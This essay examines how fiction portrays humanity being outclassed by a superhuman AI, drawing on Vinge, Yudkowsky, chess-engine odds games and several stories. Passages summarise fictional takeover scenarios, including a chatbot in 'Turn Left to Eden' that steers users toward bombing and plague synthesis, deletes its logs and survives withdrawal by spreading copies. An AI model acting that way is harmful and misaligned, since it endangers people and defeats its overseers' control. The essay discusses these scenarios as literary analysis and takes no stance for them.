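# Outclassed, not outgunned: how fiction shows humans losing to a superhuman AI

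## Two ways for humanity to lose in a story

Stories in which artificial beings defeat humanity go back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot". In the play, factories mass-produce artificial workers, governments arm them as soldiers, and the workers kill every human but one. Robot armies have been common in science fiction ever since. In a smaller group of stories, many of them recent, a machine starts with no army and defeats humanity because it thinks better than people do. Some of these are by writers who worry about real artificial intelligence: Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who has argued for about two decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity; Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist.

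Humanity is *outgunned* when it loses to an opponent with more or better weapons, numbers or resources, as Čapek's humans do. It is *outclassed* when it loses to an opponent that chooses better actions, even with equal or inferior weapons and resources. For example, the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), imagined a captive locked in a house with only a limited data connection to the outside and to the captors. The captors control the house and the connection, but they think a million times more slowly than the captive. While one of them spends a minute composing a reply, the captive has almost two years to think, and Vinge had little doubt that the captive would find a way out.

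The two kinds of defeat can overlap, since a clever opponent can acquire weapons. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* list some of the questions covered in "We'd Lose", a chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They include how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Such an AI starts with nothing and may end up with the best weapons on the planet. It has still outclassed its victims if it got those weapons through its own choices.

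The difference matters in practice to storytellers because a writer can create a weapon just by describing it. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Superiority", published in August 1951, the narrator lists his fleet's main weapons in one sentence, which Acquisition Talk's *A cautionary tale of trying to leap-frog at expense of proven tech* (2019) reprints: a homing torpedo, a steerable kind of ball lightning, and "the various modifications of the Klydon beam". Readers don't need to know what a Klydon beam is to accept it. But a writer can't show intelligence just by describing it. After writing "The general devised a brilliant plan", the writer still has to invent the plan, and readers will judge for themselves whether it is brilliant.

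### Better weapons and worse judgment

"Superiority" also shows that a side can have better weapons and still use poor judgment. The story is a plea to a court by the former commander of a defeated fleet, who insists that his side lost to "the inferior science of our enemies". His side starts the war with an advantage in ships and firepower. After a battle goes less well than expected, Norden, the new chief of research, persuades the commanders to develop new weapons because the existing ones have reached their limits.

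SF Magazines' review of the issue in which the story appeared, *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction #9, August 1951*, quotes the passage where this policy begins to do damage. A battleship vanishes on a training flight because its own long-range radar can set off the new weapon, the Sphere, at the moment of launch. The repair is simple but takes a month. Norden then announces that he has increased the Sphere's radius tenfold, which multiplies the volume it covers, and so the chance of destroying a ship, by a thousand. The modifications start again, and everyone agrees that the delay will be worth it. Meanwhile, the factories have been producing no torpedoes. The enemy attacks, and the fleet, short of ammunition, retreats and loses two star systems and a fortress.

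Later inventions also fail. One of them displaces matter and puts it back very slightly out of position, which the Arthur Clarke Fansite (2007) points out ruins the electronics but somehow spares the crew. The site also reports that Clarke said he based the story on the German V2 rocket programme, which absorbed resources and arrived too late to influence the war. In the Lyncean Group's summary, the enemy in "Superiority" wins with a larger fleet and obsolete weapons. Defence writers like the story for this reason, and War on the Rocks recommends it for its "disturbingly familiar military technical failure modes".

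Clarke's enemy does nothing ingenious and just keeps building ships that work. The reader spots Norden's errors long before the narrator admits to them, and the comedy depends on this. To write the losers, Clarke only had to reason less well than he could, which most competent writers can do. Strictly speaking, the narrator's fleet is outclassed, at least until the enemy's growing numbers leave it outgunned as well. But the reader finishes the story feeling cleverer than the losers and not particularly in awe of the winners. This makes it a poor model for a story about a superhuman AI, because if humanity loses through its generals' foolishness, readers will naturally conclude that better generals would have won.

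### The story John Campbell turned down

Writing a winner who is cleverer than everyone, including the author, is a different task, and Vernor Vinge gave the best-known account of why it is difficult. He wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962 while still at school, according to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), and *Analog*, edited by John W. Campbell, published it four years later. Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgery has given roughly human intelligence and whose brain is wirelessly linked to a vast database. He accidentally gains access to the United States government's main records, escapes from the laboratory, and works out from scattered facts who the local Soviet spies are.

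A bright schoolboy can write a chimpanzee with a human mind and a library in his head, because the schoolboy can do everything Norman does but has to look more things up. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human being to receive the same treatment, but he did once try something similar and sent it to Campbell. *Vinge's Law*, an article on Arbital (a website of explanatory articles, with Yudkowsky among its main contributors), reproduces Vinge's recollection of how the rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

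Campbell's opening objected to the task itself rather than to the prose or plot, and the objection applied to every other writer too. Vinge concluded that writers should keep supermen offstage. Failing that, they can show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in his own story "The Idealists". Vinge added an option Campbell had not mentioned, showing the superman gone senile, and credited it to an episode of the television comedy *Quark*. Each of these approaches lets the author avoid putting the superman's thinking on the page at full strength.

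Vinge came to see the problem as wider than one rejected manuscript. He had extrapolated a technology, as science fiction writers do, until he could go no further because what happened next would depend on minds better than his. He told an interviewer in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge* that Mark Twain, brought to the twenty-first century by time machine, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he made a similar comparison using opera and a flatworm. By 1993 he thought that other writers of "hard" science fiction, the branch that tries to keep its technology plausible, were reaching the same limit, and he wrote that they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

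Vinge's own novels mostly work around the limits that superhuman intelligence sets for writers. He told Reason that the runaway growth of intelligence is present in *The Peace War* (1984) but "far offstage". For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he invented the "zones of thought", regions of the galaxy that differ in how much intelligence they permit. In some of them, a superhuman mind cannot exist. He told Lightspeed that this was a magical assumption he had made to escape those limits. A later version of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* says that science fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them well away from the plot.

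These devices suit a story about people who live near such a mind, or long after it. They help less when the mind is supposed to beat humanity during the story, because some of the actions it takes to win have to affect characters the reader is following.

### Vinge's Law

Yudkowsky turned Vinge's experience into a rule and named it after him. Vinge's Law, as stated on Arbital, is that "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." To know how a character would really think, an author has to produce the character's thoughts, and an author who can produce all the thoughts of a given mind is about as clever as that mind. A realistic character therefore cannot be much smarter than the author. This limit applies only to realistic characters, since any author can announce that a character is a genius.

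An essay on detective stories, Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law*, states nearly the same rule, that a character can think no thought the author cannot, but explains more carefully what an author can still fake. Speed is easy to fake, since a writer who is slow at calculus can describe someone who glances at an arch and names the area beneath it, just as a writer who has never held a bow can describe Robin Hood hitting a gnat in the eye. A writer can't fake a new kind of thinking this way. The essay's example is the (perhaps apocryphal) story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher punished him by making him add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that 100 + 1, 99 + 2, 98 + 3 and so on all come to 101, and that there are fifty such pairs, so the answer must be 50 × 101, or 5,050. He looked fast to his teacher because he had an idea, and an author who lacked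 that idea could not have given it to him.

Arbital reports a similar observation by the science fiction writer Larry Niven, that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but superhuman intelligence is still very hard to write. Vinge called a human-grade mind running fast, like the captive in the locked house, "weak superhumanity," and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity." To convey the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. The captive is the easy case for a writer because readers can believe in the escape just by imagining that they had more time.

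Vinge's Law is an argument from plausibility, and it allows some exceptions. A novelist can borrow Gauss's trick without being Gauss. Authors can consult experts, take stratagems from history and spend a month on what a character says in an afternoon, and Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters allows some cheating. But nobody can borrow an idea that no human has had, and a strongly superhuman mind ought to have many of those. Under the law, an author can still be confident that such a mind would win without knowing exactly how, which Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty.

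### Fair reasoning and a mind nobody can follow

Yudkowsky also did much to popularise rationalist fiction, a genre that makes the problem worse. Its characters solve problems by reasoning that an attentive reader could have followed. A short description on the Alignment Forum is stricter, requiring a fair problem that the reader could have solved first. Fanlore's *Rational Fic* dates the genre to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that Yudkowsky began in 2010. The genre's enthusiasts on Reddit keep a list of requirements, which appears in a thread started by ywecur. Nothing may happen solely because the plot needs it, and characters must get out of trouble by intelligently using what they know and have.

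The thinking behind the genre is older than the fan novel. In *Rationalist Fiction* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that nobody can go home and do what Sherlock Holmes does. Holmes happens upon the right clues and makes deductions that happen to be correct, so reading about him teaches no method. Yudkowsky preferred A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels, despite their other faults, and drew a standard from them. Van Vogt's hero gets his abilities from studying techniques that other people in his society also use, not from a mutation. Van Vogt tells the reader what some of these techniques are and shows the hero applying them in the moment, instead of having them explained triumphantly afterwards. Yudkowsky could think of only one other author who met the whole standard, Marc Stiegler in *David's Sling*. He explained that such books are rare because an author has to know an interesting reasoning technique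 to show a character using one.

One commenter disputed the verdict on Holmes, pointing out that he typically makes two deductions in a story. He explains the first, which gives the reader a template, and the text contains the clues for the second, so readers can try to solve it before Holmes does. This is a fair defence of Conan Doyle, and it applies the same test Yudkowsky used, which is whether the reader had a chance to work out the answer.

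A superhuman AI cannot easily pass that test. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist fiction*, the genre's protagonists think clearly "to the point of predictability for a sufficiently astute reader". If such a reader can predict each of the AI's moves, the AI is no cleverer than the reader, and humanity, which includes many astute people, should not have lost. If the reader cannot predict them, the AI is like Holmes, whose inferences, as Scholars Online observes, turn out right because his author guarantees it. Letting the reader check the moves afterwards, as one can check a proof without having been able to find it, would make things easier for the reader, but the author would still have to find the moves. The strict form of the genre also rules this out, since Yudkowsky criticized the Holmes stories for explaining things after the fact.

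Commenters on *Rationalist Fiction* disagreed about whether Kellhus, the hero of R. Scott Bakker's *Prince of Nothing* trilogy, outclasses his enemies or merely outguns them. Kellhus comes from an order of monks that spent centuries breeding for intellect, and the books explain his training and show him using it. One reader, who urged everyone to try the trilogy, felt strongly that "I could do that", until the actual attempt. Another, who had finished the first volume, was disappointed that Kellhus, a superb swordsman, keeps fighting his way out of trouble where he should have thought ahead. A third, who had only started it, objected that he catches arrows in flight and reads minds from the muscles of the face. A defender granted the complaint but said the series improves once Kellhus turns to politics and persuasion, which had given this reader a better idea of what a superintelligence might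 do. Bakker could fall back on Kellhus's swordsmanship, but an author who wants humanity outclassed has to supply the thinking of a character who is meant to think better than any author can.

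## Making defeat certain and the moves unknown: the chess engine

Authors can convince readers that a superhuman mind would win without being able to reproduce its thinking, and writers on AI risk usually do this with a chess analogy. Most people accept that they would lose to a good chess program, though hardly any of them could name the moves that would beat them. Writers use the analogy to persuade readers that humanity would likewise lose to a superhuman AI, in ways those readers could not predict.

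The logic goes back to Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), which imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. Asked to guess either man's next move, he would name whichever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But his belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it predicts that Kasparov will win, and that prediction could turn out false. To make it, he needs to know what Kasparov is trying to achieve and that Kasparov is good at achieving it, but not which moves Kasparov will play.

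In his other example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you have never visited. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same thing if your friend lived across town and every turn were different. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the general case, in which we become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about where they will lead as the agent gets more capable.

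A story can make defeat certain and leave the moves unknown through the order in which it reveals things. The reader first learns that the AI is far stronger than its opponents and roughly what it wants, and so concludes that it will succeed. The reader notices only afterward that the story hasn't shown the winning moves. This omission would look like a plot hole in another kind of story, but here it seems normal, because anyone who could work out the moves could have played them.

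A story has to show the AI's strength before it leaves out the AI's moves, because readers can't tell from missing moves alone whether the AI has a brilliant plan or the author hasn't thought of one. Kasparov's admirers can base their confidence on decades of published games, but a novelist has only the earlier chapters. Those chapters need to show results that the reader can judge, such as the defeat of an expert whom the reader had reason to respect.

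The reader also needs some idea of the goal. The rules of chess define the goal, but a fictional AI may want something strange or hide its purpose. Arbital's article suggests a way round this with the example of explorers who find a huge alien machine. They could recognise its pipes and power cables as good engineering without knowing what the machine was for. Readers can likewise see that an AI is doing well as it collects money, computers and allies, long before they learn why it wants them.

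Some commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* were unimpressed. One pointed out that nobody can predict a pinball's path either, though everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Others answered that if you block the hole, the ball just stops somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a road closed will take another. A story about an asteroid also has a predictable end and an uncertain path, but its characters have no opponent. If the author wants the reader to feel that the AI is one, the humans have to block some of its plans, and it has to find another way to win.

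### How certain is certain?

Chess players can put a number on their confidence. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 400 points the stronger player expects 0.91, and with a gap of 800 points, 0.99. Nothing about openings, style or particular moves goes into the formula. It predicts the result from the gap alone, which is exactly what the analogy asks the reader to do.

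An expected score of 0.99 makes a win close to certain in a tournament game, but readers of a novel may still expect the weaker side to win, because most of the adventure heroes they've met with one chance in a hundred succeeded. If we ignore draws, a player with one chance in a hundred who gets a hundred independent tries will also win at least once about 63% of the time. A writer who wants readers to accept defeat should therefore be careful about quoting odds, and even more careful about giving humanity a series of independent attempts. It's safer to let the humans play once, or to let the AI learn from each attempt.

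### Why a strange move should frighten people

The most useful part of the analogy for a writer is a thought experiment in Arbital's article. You are playing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5%. You then play a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you wrote down. You would make the same guesses about either opponent's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

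A surprising move should lower your hopes of winning against Deep Blue and raise them against RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue plays a move you thought very unlikely. It compared that move with all the others, including the one you expected, and rated it highest, so you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has randomly picked one you had good reason to think was bad, so you can expect to win sooner.

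So when the AI in a scene does something nobody expected, the characters who understand how strong it is should become more afraid. Suppose an AI has stolen forty million dollars, and investigators expect it to buy computers, but it buys a bankrupt sardine cannery. The newest investigator laughs, while the one who has spent a year losing to this AI asks for a map of everything within ten miles of the cannery. The reader is already worried without knowing what the cannery is for, and the author may not know either.

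The scene works only if a competent character first forms an expectation for the AI to violate. The AI's strength must also be established by then, or readers will side with the character who laughs. The cannery has to matter later, or readers will decide in retrospect that they were watching RandomBlue, with the author picking its moves at random.

Real spectators reason this way about strong players. At the 2026 Global Chess League, Magnus Carlsen played an odd third move against Javokhir Sindarov. According to The Indian Express' *‘He has no obvious weaknesses’* (2026), it looked for a long time like either a mistake or a deep tactical idea. Few people would have considered the second possibility if a beginner had played it. Carlsen then revealed that the move had begun as his coach's misclick in training. The coach had looked into it, and Carlsen liked the idea of taking a random move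 and making it work with a computer's help. An author can work the same way, by writing down an arbitrary strange act and then looking for a purpose that would make it a good one.

### Winning with fewer pieces

An odds game of chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces, can test whether skill makes up for missing weapons. An ordinary game doesn't test this because both sides start with the same pieces. In an odds game against an engine, the human starts with a countable advantage in pieces but may still lose because the engine plays better.

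Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Volunteers have adapted it to play with missing pieces on the chess site Lichess, and the adapted versions had played more than a million games there by December 2025. Kolby Mcgowan, who generates training games for the project, explained in the discussion thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that one side in these games starts a piece down against a network that imitates human play. Leela thus learns how to come from behind against people. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that finding the best moves matters much less in games with missing pieces than keeping up the tension. He added that the engine must often accept a still worse position to create chances, perhaps by giving away a couple of pawns. It also avoids even trades, because being behind by nine pieces to eight is better than by five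 to four.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) collects games in which the chess engine Leela started without some of its pieces, ranging from two knights to a queen and both rooks, and sorts them by the human's rating and thinking time. Gillen suspected that the results overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or give Leela a smaller handicap, while people who are losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela also replies quickly, which tempts its opponents to hurry.

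Organised matches against strong players avoid some of these problems. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the first version of Leela that played without a knight, but by December volunteers had retrained it, and it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Its 2024 match with Aleksandr Lenderman was even more one-sided (Leela Chess Zero, *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, 2024). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these bots on his home computers, gave the practice record of Joel Benjamin, a three-time United States champion, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024). In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), he described how Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost first with an extra knight and then with an extra rook. Two later events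 tested slower games and a bigger handicap (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025; Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

| Leela's handicap | Human side | Human's time per game | Human points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 7 of 10 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 4½ of 14 | Leela Chess Zero |
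| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s a move | 3 of 18 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Benjamin, practice games to January 2025 | 10 min + 3 s a move | 8 of 77 | Kaufman |
| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 2 of 16 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 min + 2 s a move | 4½ of 14 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 17 players with ratings from 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s a move | 9 of 31 | Leela Chess Zero |
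| Queen, in return for the human's knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 min + 1 s a move | 20 of 34 | Leela Chess Zero |

By the Elo formula, Benjamin's 8 points out of 77 correspond to a rating gap of about 370, even though he had an extra knight in every game. The handicap at which humans begin to win depends heavily on how long they have to think. In blitz, with about three minutes a side, even Nakamura could not match the engine with an extra rook. At queen-for-knight odds, grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster) played hundreds of games, and only Xiong finished with a winning score. His blitz rating with FIDE, the international chess federation, was above 2700.

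With more time, people do much better. Benjamin won his match at knight odds in January 2025, when he had an hour a game instead of ten minutes, although Kaufman noted that Leela broke even in the games it played without its king's knight. After the Jerusalem event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that in slow games a player with a FIDE rating of about 2400 would break even against the engine with an extra rook, and one at about 2600 with an extra knight. Having an extra rook instead of an extra knight is therefore worth about 200 rating points to the human. The same report put the difference between blitz and slow play at about 600 points. A writer who wants humanity's defeat to be believable might therefore let people keep their weapons but give them little time to think.

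Weaker players need larger handicaps. Gillen almost always loses when Leela is missing only its queen. One commenter, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life, played Leela without its bishops and knights and won on about the tenth attempt. A writer staging an odds game could use this range to choose a handicap that suits the character.

Gillen also writes, "Playing Leela feels like playing chess while tired." The player keeps blundering, yet winning doesn't feel especially difficult when it happens. The masters in Jerusalem seldom made obvious mistakes. They overlooked something deep in a complicated position that they could usually have spotted with enough time, and no one won with an accuracy score below 97%. So people who are losing to a better mind may see only their own errors, each with an ordinary explanation, and no brilliance in their opponent. This helps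 authors, who can invent human errors much more easily than superhuman moves. But they must be errors the reader would also have made, unlike those in Clarke's "Superiority", which the reader spots at once.

### Mr. Humman and Mr. Assi

Yudkowsky built a whole story on the analogy in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025). It is set in Skewers, a town in Washington State, where the middle-aged Mr. Humman considers himself a "top-tier" chess player. The rest of the town thinks Mr. Neumann is better, and Humman has not played him for years. When an international master named Mr. Assi visits and offers everyone a game, a young woman called Tessa asks Humman how he rates his chances. He says 40%. Tessa looks it up and tells him he would need a rating of 2330 for that, which matches the Elo formula for an opponent rated 2400.

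Assi beats Humman while playing two other people and editing an essay on a laptop. Humman blames luck and says he held back his best opening. He proposes that they form a professional team to cover each other's weaknesses. Later, in the grocery store, he tells Tessa that no top-tier player is really better than another. When the conversation turns to artificial superintelligence (ASI), he makes the same argument about minds, until two mosquito-sized flying robots land on their necks and kill them.

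Yudkowsky shows Assi's superiority with hardly any chess, so the reader doesn't need to follow the game to see it. The signs are how fast Assi replies, his attention to the laptop, and above all his failure, after searching for a dozen seconds, to find anything in Humman's play to compliment. Humman notices and admires Assi's speed but can't perceive that Assi's moves are better than his own. He even tells Assi that castling so early had looked like a mistake. Humman treats this much stronger player as RandomBlue, and continues to do so after losing to him.

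A commenter who plays chess objected to that detail, saying that castling early is standard advice for beginners, so no club player would find it odd. The commenter also noted that Humman's favourite, the Ethiopian opening, doesn't exist, and argued that a story about misjudging skill should take basic care with the skill it uses as its example. The criticism is fair, because the analogy depends on readers trusting the author, and a wrong detail gives expert readers a reason to trust the author less.

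Most of the other complaints concerned length and tone. The site listed the story as a 42-minute read, and several readers who agreed with Yudkowsky about AI said they had skimmed it or struggled to finish. Some thought Humman was a straw man. One reader liked him best and had hoped for a character study in which his defences gave way. This reader felt that the story abandoned its premise once the talk turned to AI, because almost anyone could have taken Humman's side of that argument. Another preferred the second half because it answered so many objections directly.

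The ending has a different weakness. Most of the story is about being outclassed, but then a weapon appears and kills the characters. One commenter worried that this would make readers think of killer robots. The AI presumably reasoned its way to those robots, but the reader sees none of its choices, whereas the chess game at least showed Assi's.

Another commenter had used the chess analogy from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a speech of about seven minutes at a local public speaking club. Most of the speech was evidence about present-day AI systems, and the commenter used the analogy only to evoke how helpless people would feel against a grandmaster. The audience was sceptical at first but seemed persuaded by the end. This is one speaker's impression, but it fits the complaints about the story. Listeners can grasp the comparison very quickly, and spending longer on it may only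 give them time to argue.

### A good move against whom?

On 6 November 2025 the blogger apriiori published *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a sequel that challenges the *Tale*'s chess reasoning. In the *Tale*, Tessa defends Elo ratings by imagining a small arrow for every position on the board, showing how much better Neumann's likely move is than Humman's. About nine in ten arrows point Neumann's way. In the sequel, Tessa wakes up outside her simulated universe and meets an alien called Forma, who asks what makes one move better than another.

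Tessa replies that chess programs can measure it, in hundredths of a pawn. Forma answers that different programs give different evaluations, and that these change when the programs run for longer. A move that is right in one game is also often wrong in another. Elite players study their next opponent's habits, and may choose an opening that a computer rates 30 hundredths of a pawn lower because they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it. Against an engine that always gives the same reply to the same position, a person could in principle memorise a winning sequence. Tessa eventually agrees that her arrows leave out something important, the players' ability to steer the game towards positions that suit them.

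The blogger does not doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but objects to the idea that the best move doesn't depend on the opponent. The odds games support this objection. Leela wins without a knight by playing moves that are good against people, and Kaufman reported that it does far better in odds play than normal engines. As an extreme example, a commenter on the *Tale* imagined two programs that never spoil a theoretically won or drawn position. One sets traps and beats every human, while the other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn, and so might never earn a respectable rating. Likewise, an AI in a story will seem cleverer if it exploits the rivalries and habits of the particular people it faces than if it carries out a plan that would have worked on anyone.

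The simple analogy also leaves out preparation, which gives the humans hope. Xiong lost more than he won on his first day at queen for knight but came out ahead later, and he said that playing many fast games against the queen-odds version had helped. In a story, characters who can practise against a copy of the AI, or study a long record of its behaviour, have a real chance of finding a weakness. An author who wants them to lose can make the AI new to them or let it prepare too. Kaufman suggested that Benjamin's practice results had slipped a little because the volunteers kept removing bad lines from Leela's openings.

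Forma's own people show how much depends on a player's goal. They play chess to be interesting, and one of their champions chooses every move by the digits of π. Tessa has no idea how to rate such players. A reader likewise couldn't predict the result of a contest with an AI that might not be trying to win.

### Where the analogy weakens

The analogy works poorly in small, closed games. Arbital's article notes that if a game is simple enough, we may already know the best play, and then no opponent can surprise us by playing better. For example, any careful adult can force a draw against a superintelligence at noughts and crosses. Chess becomes more like this as pieces are captured. The near-beginner who beat Leela explained that once Leela had only a king and a rook left, it had so few possible moves that checking each one for danger was easy.

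Many readers picture the struggle against an AI as a game with a fixed, small set of pieces and moves. A commenter on the *Tale* described trying to explain the danger to a bright young colleague, who proposed pulling the plug, then a nuclear strike, and finally a sledgehammer. The colleague was picturing one computer with one plug. A chess comparison won't persuade someone who sees the contest this way, because they believe a simple move will beat even a much stronger opponent. The writer first has to show that the contest is larger, for instance that the AI runs in several places or that people depend on it and will defend it.

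An opposite objection is that the world is too much wider than chess for anyone to dominate it in the same way. Assi himself makes this argument when he tells Humman that Humman must have many things to teach him, though not in chess, because chess is a small universe in which one player can simply be better. Tessa later argues that one mind can be better at everything, but a reader who liked Assi may remember his remark. Luck matters too, and one commenter wondered how much more deluded Humman would have become if he had happened to win a game with dice.

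The analogy also relies on the reader remembering being helpless against a better player, and some readers have no such memory. Gillen recommends playing Leela at a handicap where people with your rating win less than a third of the time, and reports that a friend understood AI risk better after a conversation about it. A novelist can't make the reader play chess but can have a character lose badly early on at something the reader knows well, such as an argument or a negotiation over money. Even then, the lesson may not last. Humman has exactly the experience the analogy relies on, and by the evening he has explained it away. Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport is familiar to more readers, since nearly everyone has been a passenger, but the driver is a friend and the passenger wants to arrive.

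## Choosing how much of the winning method to show

Once readers expect the AI to win, the author has to decide how much of its method to show. Some authors never show the AI at all, only its effects. At the other extreme, Gwern Branwen wrote a story that specifies every step of an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several routes to the same ending for Sable, the AI in their book. Other fiction has a range of solutions between these, and a writer can borrow them even though most don't involve an AI beating humanity.

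### Keeping the mind offstage

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge followed his own advice to keep supermen offstage. Human researchers open an archive billions of years old, and a malevolent superhuman intelligence, the Blight, comes to life in their machines. The prologue briefly shows its growth, but most of the novel follows two children stranded on a planet of wolf-like aliens and the small crew trying to reach them. Readers hear of the Blight's conquests mostly as news. Strangers, many of them mistaken, argue about it on a galaxy-wide message network much like the internet newsgroups of the time.

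Readers can still tell how capable the Blight is, because Vinge shows what it does to opponents whose strength readers already know. It kills another superhuman mind, one powerful enough to have rebuilt a dead man as its agent. Vinge also shows one of the Blight's plans in full. Two of the crew are Skroderiders, plant-like traders who rely on wheeled carts to move and to remember things. Late in the book, the crew discover that the Blight helped design the carts during an earlier existence so that it could control the riders. The plan takes only a sentence to explain, and anyone can see why it was a good one. Vinge had to come up with only one such plan, and readers assume that the Blight has many more.

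The novel is listed in Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026), although its most intelligent characters rarely appear. It is less useful as a model for humanity's defeat, because the Blight loses. The humans carry the device that beats it, but the device is of superhuman origin and they don't understand it, so Vinge never had to explain how people could outwit such a mind.

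The short story *Turn Left to Eden* hides even more. Its brief scenes show different futures, many of them disastrous, and a woman keeps waking from them and taking off a visor. The reader never sees a conversation with an AI. The opening mentions only "some alien competence, some arranger of matter, some calculator".

In one scene, "Insomnia", people who have spent most of their waking hours talking to a chatbot start behaving strangely. One man tries to swim across San Francisco Bay. Another, after 62 hours of conversation in a week, sets off a bomb in a station. A student breaks into a laboratory to make what he believes is a vaccine for hatred, and investigators find the DNA synthesis machine printing modified plague. They subpoena the chat logs, but someone has deleted everything except the screen-time counters. The company withdraws the model, but copies keep reappearing and finding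 new accomplices.

The author leaves out what would be the hardest part to write, a conversation that could turn a stranger into a bomber within a week. Readers still see how long each person talked, what they did next, and how the model survived attempts to stop it. The logs are deleted in the story, which also gives a plot reason for never showing the words.

Another scene, "Continuous", is much vaguer. All the trains crash on a Thursday, the internet and the power grid fail the following week, and nobody knows how to repair anything. The narrator can't tell whether a foreign state did it or something went wrong in the systems that ran everything. This is frightening, but a bad software update could have caused the same events, so the reader can't tell whether an AI outclassed these people or they had just forgotten how to run their own trains.

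In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 22* (daenerys, 2013), the commenter tondwalkar argued that J. K. Rowling could have made Hermione as clever as she liked without changing the plot of the original books. Hermione has to act through Harry, who could reject her best plans where the reader can't see, so her cleverness need not show. Wedrifid replied that a truly rational person in Hermione's position would have made a significant impact. Wedrifid's argument is better, and it applies to any offstage AI. An author can leave out all of the AI's thinking, but that thinking still has to change what happens in the story.

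### Describing the strategy without the moves

A writer can also show the contest but describe it only in general terms. The hero of Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) is Jernau Gurgeh, a brilliant game player from the Culture, a wealthy interstellar society run by superhuman machines called Minds. The Culture sends him to an empire whose citizens compete for jobs, rank and even the throne by playing an enormously complicated game called Azad.

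Banks never gives enough of the rules for anyone to play. He says that the boards are large enough to walk on, and he tells the reader who is gaining ground and which opponents have combined against Gurgeh. Readers don't need to know how the pieces move to follow Gurgeh's insight in the final match that the emperor has made his side of the board into a model of the empire, and that Gurgeh's own side has come to resemble the Culture.

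Users of LessWrong, the forum that hosts many of Yudkowsky's essays, discussed whether this method is fair. One, WrongBot, wanted to write a more rational version of the TV series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* but had no idea how to plot it. Another brought up the chess analogy and asked how to write a character smarter than yourself, even when you know what the character wants.

One respondent suggested telling the story at a higher level, so that the character might lure an opponent's defences out of line or set up a three-way attack on an important piece. They admitted that these were "evocative-but-ultimately-meaningless constructions", and suggested looking up games between masters and stealing them as a more honest alternative.

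Another reader replied "I hate hate hate this strategy" and called vague descriptions a cop-out that ruined a book no matter how well it was reviewed. This reader accepted Yasunari Kawabata's *The Master of Go* because Kawabata had fictionalised a real match that he reported on himself, but objected to *The Player of Games* because Banks hadn't worked out the game of Azad in any real detail.

The person who had suggested the method replied that it depends on the story. Leaving out the moves makes a story about chess feel hollow, but readers may not mind if chess is only the setting. Another participant, apparently Yudkowsky, wouldn't say "hate" but found that fictional supergeniuses always felt "empty and hollow", and said this was the origin of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

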